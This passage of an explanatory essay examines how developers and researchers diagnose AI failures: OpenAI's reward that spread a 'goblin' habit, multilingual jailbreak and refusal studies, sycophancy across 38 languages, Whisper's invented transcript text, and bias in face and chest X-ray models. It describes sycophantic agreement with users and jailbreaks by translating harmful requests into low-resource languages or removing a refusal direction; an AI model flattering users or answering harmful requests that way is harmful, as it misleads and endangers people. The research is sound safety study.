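On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. The setting added an instruction to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which plausibly explains some of the mentions. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But people who choose a personality called Nerdy may also talk more about fantasy games, and that difference in topics would contribute to the ratio.

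OpenAI next examined its training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, each answer gets an automatic score called a reward, and training makes highly scored kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not, which removed differences in topic. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers that contained either word.

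If the reward favoured neither kind of answer, the creature answers should score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI gives only the percentage, but 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16. Even with so few datasets, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, if the datasets were independent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the percentage does not show how much higher the creature answers scored.

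The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins without that personality. It tracked these mentions over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy instruction, and found that they rose together by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand answers with the instruction, they might also have doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from answers given with the instruction to answers given without it.

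OpenAI also describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, and the model then writes more answers like them. If developers use those answers as examples in a later round of training, the model learns the habit again, this time without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but a simple count of animal words would have included them as failures.

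In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped. But GPT-5.5, which never had the setting, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy, so the drop alone could have been mistaken for a successful repair. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

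### What remains inference in the goblin case

The same-task comparison shows that the reward favoured answers with goblins, but not that it favoured them because of the goblins. Those answers may also have been more playful, which is the style the reward was designed to encourage. Someone could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the otherwise unchanged answer again. OpenAI states that it gave high rewards to creature metaphors, but the published comparison shows only a correlation.

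OpenAI acknowledges in its wording that the spread to other conditions is also an inference. Mentions of goblins would rise both with and without the instruction if training for one condition carried over to the other, but also if something else in training encouraged them in both. Training two models that differ only in whether they receive the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI does not report such an experiment.

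OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and also filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Taking both measures makes sense for a company that wants the goblins gone, but if later models mention goblins less often, it will be unclear how much each measure contributed. OpenAI also doesn't establish how much of the original rise in goblin mentions in GPT-5.1 came from the same reward.

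### Companies as investigators of their own products

In both Anthropic cases, users were right that something had gone wrong, but their favoured explanations went beyond what they could observe. They measured the symptoms well, and Anthropic credits their reports and reproducible examples with helping it find the faults. Identifying the mechanisms, however, required records of which server had handled a request, which lines were in the system prompt or how a reward had scored two answers. Anthropic and OpenAI held those records, so they were investigating their own products.

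This gives readers reason for caution. Anthropic has a commercial interest in denying that it rations computing power, and Nolan reports that it at first implied that users were largely to blame for the problems with Claude Code. But both companies admitted specific, embarrassing mistakes, and outsiders can check some details. InfoQ mentions a user who reported that the instructions to write less were still in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user's workaround, which targeted five problems at once, reportedly improved results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the improvement could have come from fixing any of the five.

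Companies also choose which investigations to publish. An investigation that finds a bug and a fix makes a better engineering post than one that ends without an answer, so published cases probably make causes look easier to find than they usually are.

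## Why safety failures differ between languages

The Nerdy personality gave OpenAI a narrow lead, because the setting came with one instruction and one reward. A log's language column is a much vaguer clue. Conversations in two languages can differ in many ways at once, and a gap in failure rates could come from any of them:

| What "language" can stand for | How it could change the recorded failure rate |
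|---|---|
| Training coverage | The model saw less text in the language, or fewer examples of refusing harmful requests in it |
| Translation errors | A product that translates messages on the way in or out changes their meaning |
| Token counts | The same message takes more tokens, so the system cuts off more conversations |
| Topic | Speakers of the language ask about riskier subjects |
| Region | Local laws, events or filters affect what people ask and what the system may answer |
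| Client software | Speakers mostly use an older app, or another company's product with different standing instructions |
| Skill of the judge model | The judge misses failures in the language or flags harmless answers |

The English and Swahili example compared two of these, topic and token counts. Researchers can rule out topic, region and client software by sending models the same requests in every language under the same conditions. They still have to separate the effects of training coverage, translation, token counts and the judge model.

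### The expectation from 2023 and 2024

Early tests suggested that safeguards weaken in *low-resource* languages, meaning those with little text available for training. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to several studies from 2023 and 2024. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into low-resource languages. Tests with two sets of prompts, MultiJail and XSafety, also found more unsafe answers outside English. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues attributed the difference partly to safety training, which helped more in high-resource languages than in others.

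*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise with human annotators, which found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The size of the difference depended on the type of harm.

Most such tests report a *jailbreak success rate*, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues object that this single number mixes how cautious the model is in general, how hard the prompt is to refuse, how well the model handles the language, and how good the translation is.

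### Item response theory

Educational testing has the same problem. A pupil who gets half the questions right may be an average pupil or may have had a hard test. Item response theory gives each pupil an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, β, on a common scale. The chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them:

P(correct) = σ(θ − β)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and −1 gives 27%. When many pupils answer the same questions, a statistician can estimate the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, because a question that even strong pupils get wrong must be hard. A common extension multiplies the difference by α, the question's *discrimination*, which is high when the question sharply separates stronger from weaker pupils.

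Zhang and colleagues treat language models as the pupils, harmful prompts as the questions and a safe response as the right answer. They then add three terms for language:

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α_i | How sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones |
| θ_j | How safe model j is in general |
| δ_jL | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) model j is in language L than that |
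| β_i | How hard it is to respond safely to prompt i in English |
| γ_L | How much harder language L makes all prompts |
| τ_iL | How much harder prompt i in particular is in language L |

δ, γ and τ are all zero for English, which is the baseline. Psychologists call an effect like τ *differential item functioning*, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another even when people in both groups are equally able.

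A hypothetical prompt has α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, and a model has θ = 2. Swahili is slightly harder overall (γ = 0.2), the model has its own weakness in Swahili (δ = −0.3), and this prompt has a large gap in that language (τ = 0.8).

| | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | σ(2.25) = 90% |
| Swahili without the prompt's own gap | 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0 | σ(1.5) = 82% |
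| Swahili | 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2 | σ(0.3) = 57% |

The failure rate rises from 10% to 43%, mostly because of something specific to this prompt. If that is a bad translation, correcting it would bring the failure rate down to 18%, and only the remaining 8-point increase would require work on the model. As in Kitagawa's formula, the size of each part depends on the order of calculation. Starting from English, the prompt-specific effect alone would raise the failure rate by 16 points instead of 24.

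A single answer cannot show which term is responsible, so the estimates come from patterns across models and prompts. If one model does worse than the others on most Swahili prompts, that affects its δ. If most models do worse on one Swahili prompt, that affects the prompt's τ.

### Anchor prompts

Even the 1.9 million answers that Zhang and colleagues collected cannot determine all these values, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from τ for every Swahili prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The researchers therefore need *anchors*, which are prompts they assume are equally hard in every language after accounting for each language's overall difficulty.

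The researchers excluded prompts that nearly always or nearly never got a safe response. They compared responses to the rest in English and in every other language, and selected the 40 prompts that differed least. They then held the gap τ close to zero for those 40. For the other 275 prompts, they assumed in advance that most gaps would be small and a few might be large.

This works best when some gaps make prompts harder and others make them easier. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew which prompts had gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, split evenly between the two directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When all the gaps made prompts harder, 34% of the anchors were wrong with two-fifths of the prompts affected. With half affected, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking anchors at random. So if translation into Swahili made most harmful prompts sound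 innocent, the method could use those prompts as the norm, attribute the difference to the language as a whole and classify the unaffected prompts as unusually easy. In simulations that imitated the real estimates, at most 27% of the anchors were wrong, but the same method had produced those estimates.

Anchors also do not determine the split between γ and δ. Adding 1 to γ for Swahili and 1 to every model's δ in Swahili changes no prediction, so the split depends on prior assumptions. Comparisons between models in the same language do not have this problem. For individual prompts, replacing English with another language as the baseline changed almost half of the 100 largest gaps on average.

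### Models that fail most in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models, mostly small and fast ones, on the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages, including Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and gave each configuration every prompt ten times.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 of Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models fit the older expectation better, and often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

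Grok's 16 configurations come from only four models, so the 22 are not independent pieces of evidence. But the proportion is about the same with one setting per model, at 6 of 16 models. English also had the highest failure rate when all configurations were pooled, but this is partly because Grok makes up a quarter of the pool and has the highest failure rates in it.

A second test used XSafety, whose prompts came from Google Translate. Again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53, but they included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than in the first test. Which models do worst in English therefore also depends on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues cannot explain the reversal, but they suggest that developers may aim for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

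The older view is partly right. Apart from anchors, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili had a gap larger than the language's overall offset, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also more likely in low-resource languages to refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another, so a single answer is weaker evidence in those languages.

Language by itself was a poor predictor of failure. Zhang and colleagues measured predictions on held-back responses by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Predictions based only on each language's average failure rate scored 0.53. Those based only on each model's average failure rate scored 0.70, and using both the model and the language scored 0.71. The full item response model, which also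 accounts for the prompt, scored 0.94.

### Translation, token counts and the judge

Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic measures, and native speakers rated 945 pairs of prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. By either method, better translations were at most weakly linked to smaller gaps.

Bad translations nevertheless account for some of the most extreme cases. One prompt, a request for help stealing a car, was mistranslated as a question about warming a car up. It produced 7 of the 15 largest gaps, in seven languages. A model that explains how to warm up a car has not broken a safety standard, but the test may record a failure. Native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 pairs as poor or unintelligible. That is too few to have much effect on a correlation across all prompts, even if each had a large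 effect on its own result.

Safety gaps between languages can also occur when the translation is good. Native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of those 12 mentioned things specific to the United States, such as Social Security numbers, and others sounded less threatening in the target language.

A prompt's length in tokens relative to English had almost no correlation with τ (0.011). But a penalty that affected all Swahili text equally would show up in γ instead. The prompts are also short, so they could not trigger the kind of cut-off that caused failures in the chatbot example.

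The judge model, GPT-5.2, agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of 300 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it averaged 0.96 in English but 0.73 in Bengali and 0.74 in Javanese, with only 30 responses in each language. A judge that makes more mistakes in one language can create a gap between languages by itself. Three judge models disagreed about 18% of the responses to prompts with the 100 largest gaps, compared with 10% of the rest, so judging errors may explain a few extreme values but not the general pattern.

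### Refusing and failing to understand

A model can also avoid an unsafe answer because it does not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of its responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Excluding these responses raised the failure rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. However, they counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so the check would miss cases where the model refused because it had understood only part of the message.

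Small open models fail to understand requests much more often. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked models for English summaries of harmful requests in several languages. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99% of English requests, but of only 10% to 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. When these models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, an automated audit classed only 18% of their harmless answers as real refusals. In another 79%, the model cited the language as the problem or gave no usable answer. A log that recorded only harmful outputs would make such a model look safer in Igbo than it is, and an upgrade that improved its Igbo could make failures more frequent.

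Nawal and colleagues also took the language trait apart. In their test, a user asks for something harmful and supplies the address of a web page that would help. The model first decides whether to fetch the page and then writes an answer. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately:

| What changed from English | Result |
|---|---|
| The request | Ten models fetched the page 67.4% of the time instead of 46.9% |
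| The page | No consistent increase in harmful answers across eight models |
| The required answer, with the page already translated | In four commercial models, harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mostly in Chinese and Hindi |

The four commercial models fetched pages for 73% of harmful requests in Igbo, compared with 39% in English. The rate for harmless requests stayed near 95%, so a general increase in fetching does not explain the difference.

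The language of a request affects whether it leads to a fetch, so comparing answers only after a fetch creates a selection problem. Nawal and colleagues also compared requests that the same model had let through in both languages. The commercial models still gave more harmful answers outside English. Neither Grok nor DeepSeek was among the ten models, so these results do not contradict the reversal Zhang and colleagues found.

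### Harm that a model registers but does not refuse

If a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, but if they have access to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, they can look for signs that it detected the harm.

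Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Amharic. They refused about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

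In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts, its highest rate in any of the six languages, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. Without the harmless prompts as a control, an analyst would think Qwen was safest in Yoruba, even though it could hardly tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in that language.

Next, Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. In most languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages, so many may have fallen short of the level that leads to refusal.

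Aziz and colleagues changed the activations directly to test whether the score is more than a correlate of refusal. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though they needed a larger addition than high-resource languages did. The prompts stayed the same, so differences in topic or translation cannot explain these changes.

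The intervention shows that the direction influences refusal. It is weaker evidence about why the models originally failed, because earlier work found that adding such a direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Adding enough of the direction might produce a refusal whatever caused the original failure.

Aziz and colleagues partly answered this objection with a more selective repair. They trained a classifier, mostly on high-resource languages, to detect harmful prompts, then added the direction when it flagged a prompt and removed it otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. The classifier had missed the harm in 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, but in 68% of Qwen's it had detected the harm and the model answered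 anyway.

This partly revises the explanation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which found that refusal works through similar directions in different languages but that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) supports the idea that the fault occurs later. It found nearly the same harm direction in English and Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, and changing that direction altered refusals. But a separate process produces the refusal later, as the model writes its answer.

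### Disagreement about model internals

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). They computed a harm direction from English prompts alone and measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% remained in most combinations of model and language. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

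A model may still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when only a small part of the English gap remains. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 points above harmless ones in English but only 1 point above them in Hausa. If the Hausa scores have a standard deviation of half a point within each group, a harmful prompt will still outscore a harmless one 92% of the time. But some of the figures are negative, such as −7% for Amharic in Llama, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average. These negative figures conflict with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found scores well above chance in every language. The two teams used different prompts, model layers and ways of calculating the direction, and any of these could explain the conflict. Oppong and colleagues also analysed activations instead of answers, so their measurements do not show how often the models refused.

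Changing a model's activations may not isolate the cause of a safety failure either. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) broke activations into smaller features and found that safety features overlapped with language-identifying features in Llama and Qwen, but much less in Gemma. Suppressing features linked to harm in Hindi made all three models safer, but it also made Llama and Qwen write noticeably less Hindi. Another experiment replaced Vietnamese safety features in Qwen with Chinese ones. Harmful responses fell by 4 percentage points, but the share of text in Vietnamese fell by 61 points, which measuring only harm would have missed.

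### Sycophancy in 38 languages

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models and 38 languages. In languages with little training data, models may write so badly that nobody can tell whether they agree. The researchers therefore gave each model a user's opinion and two ready-made replies, one agreeing and one not. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each reply, averaged per token so that length would not decide the result, and counted the more probable reply as the model's preference.

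Agreement was more common in the five languages with the least training data, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource ones. It rose from 24% to 35% in Llama, from 26% to 45% in Qwen and from 28% to 57% in Mistral. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones.

The method requires a model to understand the prompts but not to write well. A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, and several of the high rates are close to 50%. Suppose Qwen understood only a fifth of the prompts in those five languages, agreed with its usual 26% of those, and guessed on the rest. Its rate would be 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 50% = 45%, which matches the observed rate without any increase in its preference for agreeing. Rates above 70%, which some models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, are harder to explain as guessing,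 but they could still arise if the agreeing reply had more predictable wording. Scoring both replies without the user's message would help to check this.

Shah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to some languages needing many tokens per word. Their main evidence is a correlation, which has the same weakness as the one between token counts and accuracy in African languages. They also point to Sarvam-M, which is no more sycophantic in its target Indian languages than in high-resource ones. But its developers adapted both its tokenizer and its training data to those Indian languages, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Translation also varied by language, since one system handled nine of the high-resource languages and none of the others, although two people per language reviewed the results.

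### From matched prompts to real traffic

All these tests hold the content of requests constant, and real traffic does not. They also concentrate on requests chosen to provoke failures, whereas a log contains mostly ordinary ones. The share of conversations that end in an unsafe answer to a harmful request is a product:

share of requests that are harmful × share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer

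A jailbreak test measures only the second factor, the failure rate on harmful requests. Grok's rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. If 0.1% of English requests in a log were harmful and 0.3% of Bengali requests were, these failures would make up 0.022% of conversations in English and 0.037% in Bengali. Failures would then be more common in Bengali conversations, even though Grok is more likely to fail on a harmful request in English.

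Real users' messages also differ from translated prompts because users use local expressions, mix languages and refer to local events. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite literal translations to suit local culture, and the rewriting strengthened the English harm signal in some models and languages and weakened it in others. A test with literal translations could therefore err in either direction. Such a test also includes translation mistakes that people never make when writing in their own language. A log may also have only one language column, even when a user writes in Hindi, the system retrieves an English page and the answer mixes languages.

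Few, if any, studies published in 2025 or 2026 compare safety failures between languages in real multilingual logs. Almost all the recent evidence comes from controlled tests. A developer who sees more failures in Bengali can use those tests to choose which mechanisms to check. But the developer has to use the product's own traffic to measure what share of Bengali requests are harmful and how accurate the judge model is in Bengali.

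## Why failures differ between groups of users

A researcher who suspects that a request's language causes a failure can translate the request and send it again. Researchers can't change a user's illness, age or skin colour this way, but the system receives only a recording, photograph or message, which they can alter. In several well-studied cases, researchers looked for a more specific cause of a gap between groups and found only a partial explanation.

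### Invented text in transcripts of people with aphasia

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened to people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They split research interviews with 437 Americans, some with aphasia and some without, into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. In spring 2023 they ran every segment through Whisper twice. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more than the person had said, and checked these by hand.

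Researchers confirmed invented text in 187 audio segments. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% included something harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false web address. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript included an invented claim that he had killed a number of people.

| | Speakers with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 5,335 | 7,805 |
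| Segments with invented text | 92 (1.7%) | 95 (1.2%) |
| Average share of a segment without speech | 41% | 15% |
| Average words per segment | 12 | 16 |

Invented text appeared in 92 of the aphasia segments. At the control group's rate, it would have appeared in 65. Matching the two groups on age, gender, race, education and other characteristics did not narrow the gap. In the matched segments, the rate was 1.8% for the aphasia group and 1.1% for the control group.

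Koenecke and colleagues suspect the pauses. People with aphasia often stop to search for words, and Whisper may fill the gap with text of its own. That makes silence a mediator:

aphasia → long pauses → invented text

Adjusting for silence would show whether Whisper would still invent more text for people with aphasia if they paused no more than other speakers. Engineers need to know that, but even if the difference disappeared, that would not show that Whisper serves people with aphasia equally well, because pauses are part of how they speak. If an employer uses Whisper to transcribe a job interview, an invented sentence can harm the applicant whether or not a pause caused it.

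The evidence that pauses explain the gap is also thinner than it first appears. Within each group, the segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the others: 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of invented text while the others stay fixed. One can use its coefficients to work out roughly how much each path contributes:

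| Difference between the groups | Effect on the odds of invented text for speakers with aphasia |
|---|---|
| Silence: 41% instead of 15% | × 1.28 |
| Words: 12 instead of 16 | × 0.80 |
| Aphasia itself, with silence, words and demographics fixed | × 1.44 |

More silence raises the odds by about as much as fewer words lower them. The remaining factor is 1.44, almost the same as the ratio in the raw data (1.42). Its 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 2.16, so the remaining effect could be zero or considerably larger than the original gap. Silence is probably one of the mechanisms, but these figures don't show that it is the only one.

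Silence may still explain part of the remaining difference, because the regression measured it as a share of each segment rather than in seconds. Speakers with aphasia had 2.7 times the share of silence but about five times as many seconds (6.8 against 1.3). If Whisper's errors depend on the number of seconds, the regression would attribute some of the effect of silence to aphasia.

An experiment can separate the effect of silence from the effect of who is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes adding noise or silence to recordings of speech. The longer the addition, the more likely Whisper was to invent text. The words and the voice stayed the same, so neither can explain the increase. This supports the second arrow in the diagram, but the experiment does not measure how much of the gap between groups that arrow accounts for.

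When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments through Whisper in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, 9 of them from speakers with aphasia. A fix can therefore reduce failures for everyone and still leave the affected group with a larger share of those that remain, though 12 cases are too few to be sure that this happened. Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced no comparable inventions on the same segments. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful inventions from a modified Whisper on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though 10 of them produced repetitive loops. These comparisons favour the other systems, because Koenecke and colleagues picked the segments for Whisper's failures, and the test would miss a system's failures on other recordings.

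More recent work focuses on recordings without speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a version of the model that invents text on such recordings over 80% less often, with no loss of accuracy on speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (September 2026) cites an earlier finding that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. A fix for this problem should help anyone who pauses for long, including some very old people and people speaking a second language. Testing whether it closes the gap for people with aphasia would require repeating the original comparison on all the segments.

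### Skin tone and errors in face analysis

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that label a photograph as showing a man or a woman. They used portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. The products are long out of date, but the finding led to two attempts to find out whether skin tone was the cause.

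In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues rebuilt the collection of portraits and tested the Watson classifier from IBM, their employer. Watson correctly classified 82.5% of dark-skinned women and 98.5% of light-skinned women. They then changed only the brightness of the skin in each photograph, using a quick method and a slower, more realistic one. Among the 212 dark-skinned women, lightening the skin corrected only 5 of Watson's errors with the quick method and 9 with the realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect.

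The effect looks larger as a share of the errors. Watson had misclassified 33 to 37 of the 212 women (the paper's figures differ slightly), so the quick lightening method corrected about one error in seven and the realistic method about one in four. Most of the errors remained with either method, and a developer who had removed the classifier's sensitivity to skin tone would still have had most of the gap.

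Hair was the next suspect. Most of the dark-skinned women whom Watson took for men had short hair:

| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Standardisation, the method used for the English and Swahili conversations, gives an estimate of how much of the accuracy gap hair length could explain. These figures imply an overall accuracy of 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women, each a little below what the paper reports. If short hair were as uncommon among dark-skinned women as among light-skinned women, accuracy for dark-skinned women would be 84%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 11, so hair length would account for less than a third of it.

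Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the photographs to remove the hair, and the gap persisted. Watson's finished classifier could not process cropped faces, so they trained new ones. With features from Watson's face software, accuracy was 66% for dark-skinned women and 81% for light-skinned women. They took this as evidence that hair did not explain the gap. The result shows that a classifier can have such a gap when no hair is visible, but hair may still have contributed to Watson's errors. They finally suggested that differences in lips, eyes, cheeks and make-up are responsible, based on another classifier and a technique that highlights parts of a face sufficient for a decision. They did not test this hypothesis by changing those features.

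Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used artificial faces instead of photographs. All four authors list Amazon Web Services as an affiliation, but they tested two research classifiers of their own. They asked people to rate 5,000 images from a face generator for age, gender, skin tone, hair length and other attributes, then used the ratings to work out how to change one attribute while disturbing the others as little as possible. Next they made 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these faces too, because the generator did not always produce what the researchers intended.

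On real portraits of politicians, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the artificial faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but the classifiers still made more errors on women, and their error rates also varied with hair length, age, facial hair and make-up. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the differing results for skin tone to the portraits, in which skin tone is correlated with hair length. Almost none of the light-skinned women in that collection had short hair.

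An engineer might add more dark-skinned women to the training data based on the portraits, or short-haired women and long-haired men of every race based on the artificial faces. The first change might well work too, because many of the added women would have short hair, but it would do less for light-skinned women with short hair, who have the same problem.

The artificial faces also have confounders. When the researchers lengthened a man's hair, the generator often added a beard, which may be why long hair did not increase the errors on men. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings would have made them more accurate on dark-skinned women and could have hidden a real effect of skin tone. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the analysis could not correct for them.

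Both experiments also change only skin tone, whereas the people in the original test differed in facial structure, hairstyle and much else. Race is a bundle of such elements, so finding that one has little effect does not show that the group is treated equally. The systems in the original test did give more wrong answers for dark-skinned women. A later paper, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), also uses artificial faces, to test systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. It needed 555,000 human judgements of 48,000 pairs of images, partly because an artificial face has no true identity to check the answer against.

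### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In medical imaging, unlike with transcripts and faces, researchers dispute what the right answer is. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on 707,626 X-rays from three public collections. Each X-ray has labels for a list of diseases, or the label "no finding" if none is present. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients whom the model labels "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide whom to see first, these patients would wait longest.

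In the largest collection, from a hospital in Boston, the models underdiagnosed women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic patients more often than White ones. Underdiagnosis rates were also high for patients under 20 and for those with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. In another collection, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80, but the test set had only 37 images of patients over 80 labeled "no finding".

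Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered whether the models were less accurate for some groups. If so, the models would more often label both ill patients healthy and healthy patients ill in those groups. They found that groups whose ill patients were more often labelled healthy generally had healthy patients labelled ill less often. The models erred towards "healthy" for these groups, which the researchers interpreted as an existing bias in medicine that the models amplify.

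Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, accept that the models may be unfair but argue that the study could not show it. They list three ways the data can differ between groups: the groups may differ in age and other characteristics, they may have different rates of disease, or doctors may have mislabelled one group more often than another.

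Different rates of disease alone can make a model's errors differ between groups. Bernhardt and colleagues note that in one of the collections, 7% of White women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40. Suppose a model is given an X-ray whose appearance is three times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones, and can roughly identify the patient's group. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the patient is healthy is 18% for the older White woman and 44% for the younger Black woman. If the model labels patients healthy when that chance is above 30%, it would label the first ill and the second healthy. Both probabilities may be correct, but among ill patients, the model would miss disease more often in the younger Black women. Healthy women in that group would also get fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed this same lean towards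 "healthy".

Mislabelling by doctors is harder to deal with, because the researchers tested the models on labels from the same source as the training labels. Suppose a group has 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients, and doctors wrongly recorded 200 of the ill ones as healthy:

| | Model that recognises every illness | Model that has learned the doctors' habit |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients it misses | 0 | 200 |
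| Errors according to the recorded labels | 200 | 0 |

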